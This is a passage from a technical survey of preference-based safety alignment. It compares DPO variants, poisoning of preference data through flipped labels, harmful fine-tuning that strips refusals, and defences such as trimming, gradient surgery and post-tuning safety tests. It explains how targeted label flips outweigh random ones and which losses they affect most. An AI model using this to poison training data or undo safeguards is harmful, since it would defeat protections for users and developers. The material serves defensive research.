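Later fixes change the loss instead of the data. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that the weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows. The same weight scales both the push towards the refusal and the push away from the harmful answer, so a large fall in the harmful answer's probability ends both. They also argue that the gradient can make answers outside the dataset more likely and the refusal less likely.

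Their method, DOOR, gives each half its own term. The refusal gets an ordinary SFT loss, whose weight does not depend on the harmful answer. The harmful answer h gets

−(2/β) · log σ( −β log[ π_θ(h | x) / π_ref(h | x) ] )

which pushes it down with a weight that starts at 1 and fades as it becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and a fall of 10 units, that weight is 0.54, while the refusal's weight is still 1. DOOR also trains the model to return to a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that a safety-trained model favours more than the reference does, such as "cannot".

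The table gives harmful compliance rates, in per cent, for two kinds of test. In one, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. In the other, a conversation led up to the harmful request over several turns. The DPO and SFT models had the same training on interrupted harmful answers.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, supplied opening | Gemma 2 2B, supplied opening | Llama 3 8B, several turns | Gemma 2 2B, several turns |
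|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 34.6 | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1 | 1.0 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 6.0 | 52.1 | 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 0.9 | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 0.5 | 44.7 | 34.7 |

DOOR clearly beat DPO when the opening of the answer was supplied, but SFT alone did almost as well as DOOR. Most of DOOR's advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from training directly on the refusal, with a smaller contribution from making the harmful answer less likely. In conversations of several turns, only W-DOOR helped much, and mainly on Gemma.

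Zhao, Cai and colleagues did observe displacement: after a harmful opening, DPO left the tokens of safe answers less probable than in the original model. But they trained the models to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and DPO still made them safer in most tests, so this is not the failure that Razin and colleagues found. DOOR alone might not prevent that failure, because if the rejected answer were another refusal, DOOR's second term would train the model away from refusing.

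### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, address a different imbalance. They estimate how well a model understands an answer by the answer's mutual information with the prompt, I(x, y), which measures how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer's tokens. They argue that when this value differs greatly between the two answers in a pair, the model overfits to one of them instead of learning the preference. To support this, they split a safety dataset into pairs with small and large differences. The pairs with large differences produced bigger margins in training but slightly less safe models than the pairs with small differences.

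Balanced DPO (B-DPO) multiplies the two halves of the margin by separate weights:

λ_w = 2·I(x, y_l)^α / ( I(x, y_w)^α + I(x, y_l)^α ), λ_l = 2·I(x, y_w)^α / ( I(x, y_w)^α + I(x, y_l)^α )

The better-understood answer gets the smaller weight, and α sets how strongly the weights react. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in DPO. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

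| Model | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |

On Qwen2, the weights alone raised DPO's 84.0% to 85.3% and the extra factor alone raised it to 86.6%, so the gain to 92.0% depends on using both. In the same paper, DPO and SafeDPO also made Mistral less safe against prompts with an automatically generated ending designed to defeat refusals. Mistral gave safe answers to these prompts 77.0% of the time before training, 65.3% after DPO and 46.7% after SafeDPO. B-DPO raised the figure to 81.8%. The same DPO and SafeDPO models had become safer on plain harmful requests, so testing only those requests would have missed the loss.

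B-DPO does not test for likelihood displacement, and its weights could even encourage it. For unsafe prompts, the researchers found that the safe answer generally had higher mutual information than the harmful one, so B-DPO gives it the smaller weight. If its mutual information is twice as high and α = 1, the weights are 0.67 for the safe answer and 1.33 for the harmful one. In the first table of this section, the model without displacement would then have a margin of 1.47 and the one with displacement 1.87, whereas DPO gives both the same margin. The improved safety scores suggest that this did no great harm with pairs of safe and unsafe answers, but they are not evidence about pairs of two refusals.

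### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed their method, Suan, partly to prevent displacement. Its loss is

L = −log σ( log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) + τ ) + β · R

where R is the sum, over both answers, of log cosh( ½ log[ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] ).

The first part compares the two answers' current probabilities without using the reference model. In the worked example, the refusal leads by 5 units before training, so with τ = 1 the weight on the first update is only 0.0025. If the refusal started 40 units behind, as in the earlier example of a model that kept complying, the weight would be almost 1. Suan therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

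R is zero when neither answer's probability has changed, and it grows if either rises or falls. It therefore penalises displacement directly, and β actually controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. When the researchers tracked Gemma 2 during training, the preferred answers lost much of their probability under DPO and SafeDPO but stayed much closer to their reference probabilities under Suan.

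The next table shows their results averaged over eight models. SORRY-Bench measures harmful compliance, OR-Bench measures refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model judge scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 5.

| Training | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.3 | 1.9 | 4.11 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 31.7 | 3.79 |
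| IPO | 29.9 | 4.0 | 4.09 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3 | 20.6 | 2.95 |
| Suan | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.24 |

Suan gives up some safety compared with DPO in exchange for far fewer needless refusals, though the researchers tuned only their own method.

DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers here too, at least in Gemma 2, but the models came to refuse too much instead of too little. The pairs contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones, so some of the lost probability could go to other refusals. A fall in the preferred answer's probability can therefore accompany either more or less refusal, depending on what the pairs contrast.

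Cherednichenko and Klypa did not train on pairs of two refusals, but Suan's loss gives some reason to expect it to handle them better than DPO does. Suppose that two refusals start equally probable, that training can move each one independently, and that τ = 1 and β = 0.1. The two parts of Suan's loss would balance once the gap between the refusals reached about 2.5 units, whereas DPO would keep widening it. In a real network the two refusals would move together, and even a small gap might lead to fewer refusals, so testing this would require running Razin and colleagues' experiment with Suan.

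## What happens when only some preference labels are reversed?

Reversed DPO swaps the labels in every pair. Ordinary preference datasets also contain reversed labels, but fewer of them. Some are mistakes, as when an annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Others may arise because two careful annotators disagree about which answer is better, or because a contributor reverses labels on purpose to change how the trained model behaves.

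Asking several people to rate each pair reduces the effect of careless mistakes. If annotators err independently 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. More ratings do not remove honest disagreement. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found disagreement about the better answer in 24% of pairs, leaving out cases where every preference was slight. If a malicious contributor is the only person to label a pair, there is no second rating to compare with theirs.

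Annotators can also disagree about the rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF against a stricter policy. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline answers, which gave harm-related facts in a neutral tone. The changes came from the difference between the two policies and were not random.

Even a correct label can have little to do with refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators had marked the safer of two answers. In 82.2% of the pairs, the preferred answer was unsafe. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of pairs. Only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Flipping 10% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels at random would therefore make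 only about 1.6% of the pairs favour an unsafe answer over a safe one.

### How random flips limit the margin

Suppose a dataset contains many identical comparisons between a safe answer and a harmful one, and a share ε of the labels point the wrong way. With m as the margin of the safe answer over the harmful one, the average loss is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

and its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε). The slope is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is

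m = log[ (1 − ε) / ε ]

In the worked example, β was 0.1 and the refusal's log-probability started 5 units higher than the harmful answer's. The table shows what this difference would be after ideal training.

| Labels reversed (%) | Best margin | Shift towards the refusal | Refusal's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 46 | 51 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 22 | 27 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 11 | 16 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
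| 75 | −1.10 | −11 | −6 |

When half the labels are reversed, they carry no information and training does not change the model. Above 50%, training shifts the model towards the harmful answer, although in this example the refusal remains more likely until about 62% of the labels are wrong. With no wrong labels, the margin has no finite optimum. A few random errors give it one, which limits how far ideal training moves the model.

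Wills and colleagues give this formula for honest disagreement, with ε as the share of people who prefer the other answer. The loss leads to the same margin of 1.10 whether 25% of people really prefer that answer or 25% of the labels are mistakes. This margin summarises people's opinions correctly in the first case but is too small in the second.

The formula also implies that a reversed pair has more influence than a correctly labelled one. When 10% of labels are reversed, the weight at the best margin is 0.1 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.9 for a reversed pair, so the reversed tenth of the data has as much total influence as the other nine tenths.

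Real datasets rarely repeat a comparison, so a large network can partly fit each wrong label separately instead of averaging over them. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the small pretrained model Pythia-2.8B with DPO and tracked how much each pair contributed to the gradient. A minority of pairs supplied a growing share of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out preferences stalled or fell.

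### Measured losses of safety

The same researchers flipped random labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. Before training, an automatic judge rated 73.3% of the model's answers to the test prompts unsafe. DPO with the original labels lowered this to 57.1%. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, the rates were 60.8%, 66.3% and 69.1%, so flipping 30% removed about three quarters of the improvement. A second judge rated far fewer answers unsafe throughout. By its ratings, flipping 10% of the labels did no harm, but flipping 30% again removed about three quarters of the improvement.

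The result fits the formula, since the best margin with 30% of labels flipped is still positive and the model remained slightly safer than before training. But DPO had an unusually weak effect on Pythia-2.8B. With the original labels, DPO cut unsafe answers from 66.8% to 11.3% on Llama 3.2 3B, which the flip experiment did not include.

Two other papers found losses in broader measures of quality. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, reports that the DPO model's win rate fell markedly when up to 40% of the labels were flipped. A method that also used a separate reward model held up best, because the flips did not affect the reward model's scores. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, by 8.7%.

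### Losses that allow for random flips

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. If L(m) is the ordinary DPO loss, the cDPO loss is

(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

This loss has the same form as the average loss above, so even on a correctly labelled pair the margin stops growing at log[(1 − ε)/ε]. That prevents the model from fitting any single label without limit, but it does not undo the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the developer also sets ε to 10%, the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

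Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the plus sign to a minus and rescale. Their robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

[ (1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

When the rDPO loss is averaged over random label flips at rate ε, the unwanted terms cancel, leaving exactly L(m), the loss that correct labels would have given. But on each reversed pair, rDPO trains the model more strongly in the wrong direction than DPO does, and it depends on the more numerous correct pairs to outweigh this.

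The next table gives the weight on further updates for a pair whose label the loss takes at face value, with ε = 10%.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's weight, and when the result is negative, the update pulls the margin back. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight, so the weight does not fade towards zero as DPO's does. The rDPO loss for a single pair therefore has no lower limit, and the weight no longer keeps training from pushing an answer down forever.

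cDPO and rDPO both keep every pair, but cDPO reduces the margin on every correctly labelled one. rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with correct labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. Both methods also need an estimate of ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning by cross-validation.

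In the main test, GPT-2 had to write positive film reviews after training with 40% of the preference labels flipped. The average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on correct labels. The flips were random and their rate was known, as the theory requires.

Other methods use the model's margins to estimate which labels are wrong. Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Once training is under way, CompassDPO partly swaps the labels of a few pairs that the model strongly ranks the other way, and softly caps the highest losses. The table shows the percentage of Pythia-2.8B's answers that the first judge rated unsafe.

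| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

rDPO helps a little once there are flips, and cDPO makes matters worse. A comparison on Llama 3 8B, with the original labels, suggests that this is not only a matter of correcting errors. The rates there were 26.6% for DPO, 37.9% for cDPO and 6.6% for rDPO. With ε set to zero, all three losses are identical, so the researchers presumably assumed some noise in the original data. rDPO may then have produced a safer model simply because it kept pushing after DPO's weight had faded.

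Dr.DPO and CompassDPO also have a large advantage when no extra labels are reversed, and most of CompassDPO's advantage came from capping high losses. Difficult pairs are the clean data at risk, because a correct label that the model has not yet learned looks the same as a wrong one. Liu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specifically address needless refusals.

### Why a few flips can matter more than their number suggests

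Random flips weaken the overall effect of a dataset. Deliberate flips can do more, and the reason lies in how one flip changes the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability gap between a pair's two answers:

g = ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)

As in complete reversal, the gradients for the correct and the reversed label point in opposite directions and their weights add up to one, so they differ by

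β · g

whatever the margin. This holds for any model that DPO can train, but g normally changes as the model's parameters change.

The vector g stays constant in a log-linear policy, a simple model in which every answer has a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) and a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)). The normalising sum is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the gap and leaves θ · v, where v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l). This means g equals v throughout training, so anyone with the dataset can calculate, before training begins, how a flip will change the gradient.

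In a dataset of N pairs, each flip shifts the average gradient by βv/N. Flipping one pair whose v has length 2 therefore shifts it as far as flipping four pairs whose vectors have length 0.5 and all point the same way. The total shift also depends on the vectors' directions. With β = 1, a hundred flips with vectors of length 1 shift the average gradient by 100/N if the vectors all point the same way, but by only about 10/N if their directions are unrelated.

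cDPO and rDPO, two variants of DPO that correct for random label noise, change the size of these shifts. If ε is the assumed flip rate, flipping a label shifts the gradient (1 − 2ε) times as much in cDPO as in DPO, and 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much in rDPO. With ε set to 30%, the factors are 0.4 and 2.5. Of the three methods, rDPO is therefore affected most by flips that are not random and so do not cancel.

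*PoisonBench* (2024) tests how deliberately corrupted preference data affects DPO, IPO, rDPO and two related methods. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, *PoisonBench* found that a very small amount of poisoned data causes a loss of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence based on the constant shift. Each pair gets an impact score, β times the length of v. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. K is the largest number of flips the developer thinks possible. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those K pairs but reduces their weight, most of all for the pairs with the highest scores.

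Neither version is designed to find the reversed labels. Swapping a pair's labels turns v into −v, which has the same length, so the pair gets the same score whether its labels are correct or reversed. Both versions therefore also remove correct pairs with high scores.

The main guarantee limits how far the gradient can move from the one that DPO would have on the full dataset with correct labels. For any set of up to K flips, the difference is at most

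(bias from removing pairs) + K · δ / (N − K)

where δ is the highest score left after trimming. The first term would exist even if nobody had flipped anything. Yang and colleagues prove that it is no larger than (K · δ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores.

Suppose that N = 1,000 and K = 50, and that the 50 highest scores are 2 and all the others 0.5. Under plain DPO, 50 flips could shift the gradient by at most 0.100. After trimming, the surviving flips could shift it by at most 0.026, but the bound on the trimming bias is 0.125, so the total is 0.151. This total can never be lower than the worst case for plain DPO, because it already includes that worst case, S/N. The actual bias may be much smaller than its bound, in which case trimming helps. The theorem limits the damage but, as Yang and colleagues note, does not rank the methods.

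They use the gradient to derive limits on how far the final parameters and the policy can move. They assume that the policy is log-linear, training stays within a bounded region, feature differences vary in every direction of training, and K is at least as large as the true number of flips. The limits can be loose where the loss is nearly flat. A regularised version adds a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, which tightens the limits in flat regions but introduces a further bias, even on correct data.

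### What the trimming experiments found

The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. A frozen network turned each text into 384 numbers. The trained policy was a log-linear model that used these numbers as input and could rank existing answers but not write new ones. The score was zero for 35,256 of the pairs, so flipping their labels would have changed nothing.

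The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the highest-scoring pairs, and in a pattern meant to steer training towards a target policy. The table gives the KL divergence from a policy trained with DPO on correct labels, so lower is better.

| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
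| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, as the factor of 2.5 would suggest. Dr.DPO failed for a different reason. Once the model has begun to fit the reversed labels, correct pairs have the higher loss and lose weight.

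Trim-K did very well when the flips fell exactly on the pairs it removes. Against the targeted flips, it removed only 42% of the reversed pairs, along with many correct ones, and ended up worse than undefended DPO. Combining trimming with the penalty fixed this, but most of the improvement came from the penalty, since regularised DPO without trimming already reached 0.130. WDPO, an existing method for handling differences between training and later use, did better still at 0.103, but it was almost as far from the reference policy when no labels were flipped, at 0.096.

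Smaller tests varied the share of targeted flips on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each. On HH-RLHF, the only one of the three with harmlessness judgements, the divergence with 5% flips was 0.015 for DPO and 0.039 for regularised Trim-K. With 30% flips, it was 0.120 for DPO and 0.071 for regularised Trim-K, so the defence helped only against large attacks. Trimming itself contributed almost nothing on this dataset, since regularised DPO without trimming reached 0.072 with 30% flips.

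A developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are wrong. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on correct data, trimming discarded 30% of the pairs and produced a divergence of 0.018, compared with 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In another test, with 20% of the labels wrong, they chose K by comparing each result with a policy trained on correct labels, which a real developer would not have. For the versions without a penalty, the best choice was to trim nothing in 16 of 18 runs.

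The guarantees do not extend to neural networks, where the scores change during training. In a preliminary test with a very small network and 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.115 with regularised Trim-K and 0.141 with regularised DPO. Recalculating the scores during training reduced the divergence further, to 0.106. None of the experiments trained a full language model or measured harmful answers.

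For safety training, which pairs are removed may matter more than how many. On correctly labelled data, the regularised version of Trim-K moved the policy further from the reference than removing the same number of pairs at random, so the high-scoring pairs it removed were more useful than average. A high score means that the two answers have very different features, as a refusal and a harmful answer probably do. Trim-K would therefore tend to remove dissimilar pairs first, while filtering by CHES score keeps them because they teach refusal most reliably.

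## How can developers detect and limit the loss of safety?

A developer's options depend on who controls the model after its main training. In hosted tuning, a customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and runs it on its own servers. The provider can therefore screen the data, choose the loss function, test the new model and refuse to release it. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads the weights makes those choices, and the developer cannot take the weights back, so any safeguard has to be in the model before publication.

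Tuning a model through a provider's hosted service can also remove its safety behaviour. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned in an early policy brief that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere had used very little data to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's public tuning service. That model is now obsolete, but the finding explains why providers test the models their customers train.

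### Which providers offer DPO in late 2026?

OpenAI still offers DPO, but only to some existing customers. Its DPO guide lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as the supported models. According to OpenAI's timetable, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and since July only those that had recently used a tuned model can start a job. They will lose access on 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every tuned version of them. An earlier edition of the timetable, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for GPT-4.1 nano.

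After each tuning job, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm, such as violence, threats and instructions for self-harm. If the number of failed answers in any category exceeds that category's threshold, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. The guide still advises customers to run their own tests. It also describes β as controlling how strictly the new model keeps to its previous behaviour, but β does not reliably limit how far DPO moves a model, so developers still need to test models trained with a high β.

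Microsoft offers DPO as one of three tuning methods on its Azure cloud service and lists it for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks. Before training, Azure scans the data for violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content and stops the job if any exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds the model if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Customers cannot change these thresholds. Microsoft described the checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 and labelled them a preview, so they may differ from the current checks on GPT-4.1.

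Alibaba Cloud also provides DPO tuning through its console.

### What data screening can miss

Screening catches training examples that are harmful in themselves. It is harder with DPO because a safety pair and its reversed copy contain the same text. Rejecting all harmful text would also remove legitimate safety pairs, so developers who want to keep those pairs have to check which answer is labelled as preferred.

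Even perfect screening of the training examples would not be enough, because training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on dialogue summaries and database queries weakened Llama 2's refusals. Razin and colleagues saw refusals weaken after training on pairs of refusals, which almost any screen would have passed as good safety data. A provider therefore needs safeguards that act during training, and a test of the finished model.

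### Mixing in safety data

The simplest safeguard during training is to add examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data. Model developers also do this when training their own models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft mixed safety data with ordinary preference data in both the SFT and DPO stages of its small Phi-3 models. An independent team then attacked the release candidates, and the team's findings guided the next batch of safety data.

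Mixing in safety examples works less well when more of the customer's data is harmful. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, SafeInstr, on Gemma 3 4B. They used SFT to train the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, replaced some of the customer's data with harmful examples, and used 100 safety examples for the defence. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful requests when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, and to 37.5% when 25% was harmful.

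The usual way to combine the two goals is to add their losses:

L = L_user + ρ · L_align

L_user is the loss on the customer's data, L_align is the loss on the safety examples, and ρ sets the weight of L_align. If the gradients of the two losses, g_user and g_align, point in broadly opposite directions, a step that improves performance on the customer's task makes the model less safe, and a fixed ρ may be too small to compensate.

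Yi, Li and colleagues measured this conflict with cosine similarity, which is negative when two gradients oppose each other. The similarity was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was harmful.

### Gradient surgery

Their remedy, published in August 2025, removes the part of the customer's gradient that works against safety. Each training step goes as follows:

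1. Calculate g_user on a batch of the customer's data and g_align on a batch of safety examples.
2. Calculate the inner product of the two gradients. If it is zero or positive, leave g_user as it is.
3. If it is negative, replace g_user with g′ = g_user − ( g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖² ) · g_align, which is perpendicular to g_align.
4. Update the model with g′ + ρ · g_align.

For example, a model with two parameters could have gradients g_user = (1, −5) and g_align = (1, 1), with ρ = 1. Their inner product is −4 and ‖g_align‖² is 2, so surgery adds 2 · g_align to the customer's gradient, giving g′ = (3, −3). The table shows the effect of a small step of size ε.

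| | Ordinary sum | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient | (2, −4) | (4, −2) |
| Change in customer's loss | −22ε | −14ε |
| Change in safety loss | +2ε | −2ε |

The customer's task still improves, though more slowly, and the safety loss falls instead of rising. In this example, surgery has the same effect as raising ρ from 1 to 3 for a single step. In general, surgery raises the weight on safety only when the gradients conflict, and by just enough to cancel the conflict. This may be why it interferes so little with the customer's task. At a cosine similarity of −0.16, the part it removes accounts for only about 2.6% of the gradient's squared length. Without surgery, that part would push in the same harmful direction step after step.

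The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the safety examples in the current batch. The optimiser that Yi, Li and colleagues used also rescales the gradients before applying them, so the actual update may not stay perpendicular.

SafeGrad also changes the safety loss. It penalises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the safety examples, instead of training the model to reproduce one refusal. Suppose the original model begins its answer with "I" 70% of the time, "Sorry" 29% and "Sure" 1%, and that after tuning it begins with "Sorry" 1% of the time and "Sure" 29%. For a refusal that starts with "I", the SFT loss on the first word stays at 0.357, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.94. With only ten safety examples, the model tuned with SafeGrad gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests when using the KL loss and 31.5% when using the SFT loss.

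The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Gemma 3 4B and its average accuracy on the customer's task across all the mixtures tested. The Lisa method alternates between the customer's data and safety data during tuning. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during tuning and puts them back afterwards. BESA trains the model to behave safely when a prompt contains a secret trigger, which the provider later adds to prompts.

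| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 25% | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no defence | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad was no better than SafeInstr when little of the data was harmful, but it hardly deteriorated as the harmful share grew. It also averaged 2.9% harmful answers on Llama 3 8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. Its compute use, measured as GPU memory multiplied by time, was nearly four times that of ordinary SFT. A version with the SFT safety loss used about twice as much compute as ordinary SFT, but 11.7% of its answers were harmful in a test where the full method's rate was 4.4%.

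Yi, Li and colleagues tested their own defence under favourable conditions. The harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test questions all came from versions of one dataset, so the defence drew on safe answers to much the same kinds of request. They did not measure needless refusals, used one automatic classifier to judge every answer, and tested the defence only against SFT. The projection would work in the same way with a DPO gradient in place of g_user, but how well it would protect against reversed DPO remains to be tested.

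A provider that controls training can also limit how much the probabilities of a response's opening tokens change, use one of the repaired DPO losses, or remove the preference pairs that could do the most damage if their labels were wrong.

### Testing before and after tuning

Whatever safeguards a developer uses, they need to compare the tuned model with the original on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge. Suppose a model gives 12 harmful answers to 300 harmful requests before tuning and 45 afterwards. The developer also asks 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and then tries to repair the model with extra safety data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula when a rate is close to zero.

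| Model | Harmful answers | Rate (%) | Harmless questions refused | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12 of 300 | 4.0 (2.3 to 6.9) | 10 of 250 | 4.0 (2.2 to 7.2) |
| After tuning | 45 of 300 | 15.0 (11.4 to 19.5) | 11 of 250 | 4.4 (2.5 to 7.7) |
| After repair | 9 of 300 | 3.0 (1.6 to 5.6) | 60 of 250 | 24.0 (19.1 to 29.7) |

Tuning raised the harmful compliance rate by 11 points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

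√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = 0.0235

and 1.96 times this is 4.6 points. The interval for the increase therefore runs from 6.4 to 15.6 points, well clear of zero. With a tenth as many requests, one harmful answer before tuning and five afterwards, the interval would include zero and the developer could not rule out chance.

Because both models answered the same requests, the developer can also count the answers that changed in each direction. Suppose 36 went from safe to harmful and three went from harmful to safe. If tuning had no effect on safety, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 20 million tests. Pairing the answers also narrows the interval slightly, to between 7.1 and 14.9 points. Reading the 36 new failures is often more useful than the statistics, since the failures may all concern one topic.

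The repaired model now refuses almost a quarter of harmless requests, which a developer who tests only harmful requests would miss. It gives the fewest harmful answers of any model, but only three fewer than the original, a difference well within chance. The developer has therefore restored the old level of safety but made the model much less useful.

The judge makes mistakes as well. If it detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the measured difference between the two models is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 times the true one. An observed rise of 11 points corresponds to a true rise of 12.5. This correction works only if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Tuning can change the judge's accuracy by altering a model's style, or by damaging its writing until the judge counts nonsense as safe, so people should check a sample of answers from each version.

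An average can also hide a failure in one category. If 300 requests were split evenly across OpenAI's 13 categories, each category would have about 23. Even if none of those 23 produced a harmful answer, the category's true rate could be as high as 12% (one-sided 95% limit). With 300 requests in that category and no harmful answers, the limit would fall to 1%.

It helps to retest the original model whenever the provider changes its safety test. Without a new result for that model, developers could mistake a change in the test for a change in safety. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. This is only one complaint, and someone promised in reply that an update would prevent the problem in future.

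If the loss is real, the developer can discard the tuned model and train again on changed data, or try to realign the tuned model with DPO. Either way, the developer needs to run both sets of prompts again afterwards.

### Filters on a hosted model

A provider can also stop harmful answers after the model has written them. Microsoft applies default safety policies, including content filters and blocklists, to nearly all the OpenAI models on Azure. For the models it hosts from other companies, Microsoft describes a separate service that screens prompts and answers if filtering is switched on.

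In the example, a filter that catches 80% of harmful answers would cut the tuned model's rate of them from 15% to 3%, which is lower than the original model's rate without a filter. However, the filter may miss harmful answers to the same unusual requests that the model fails to refuse, so the two safeguards are unlikely to fail independently.

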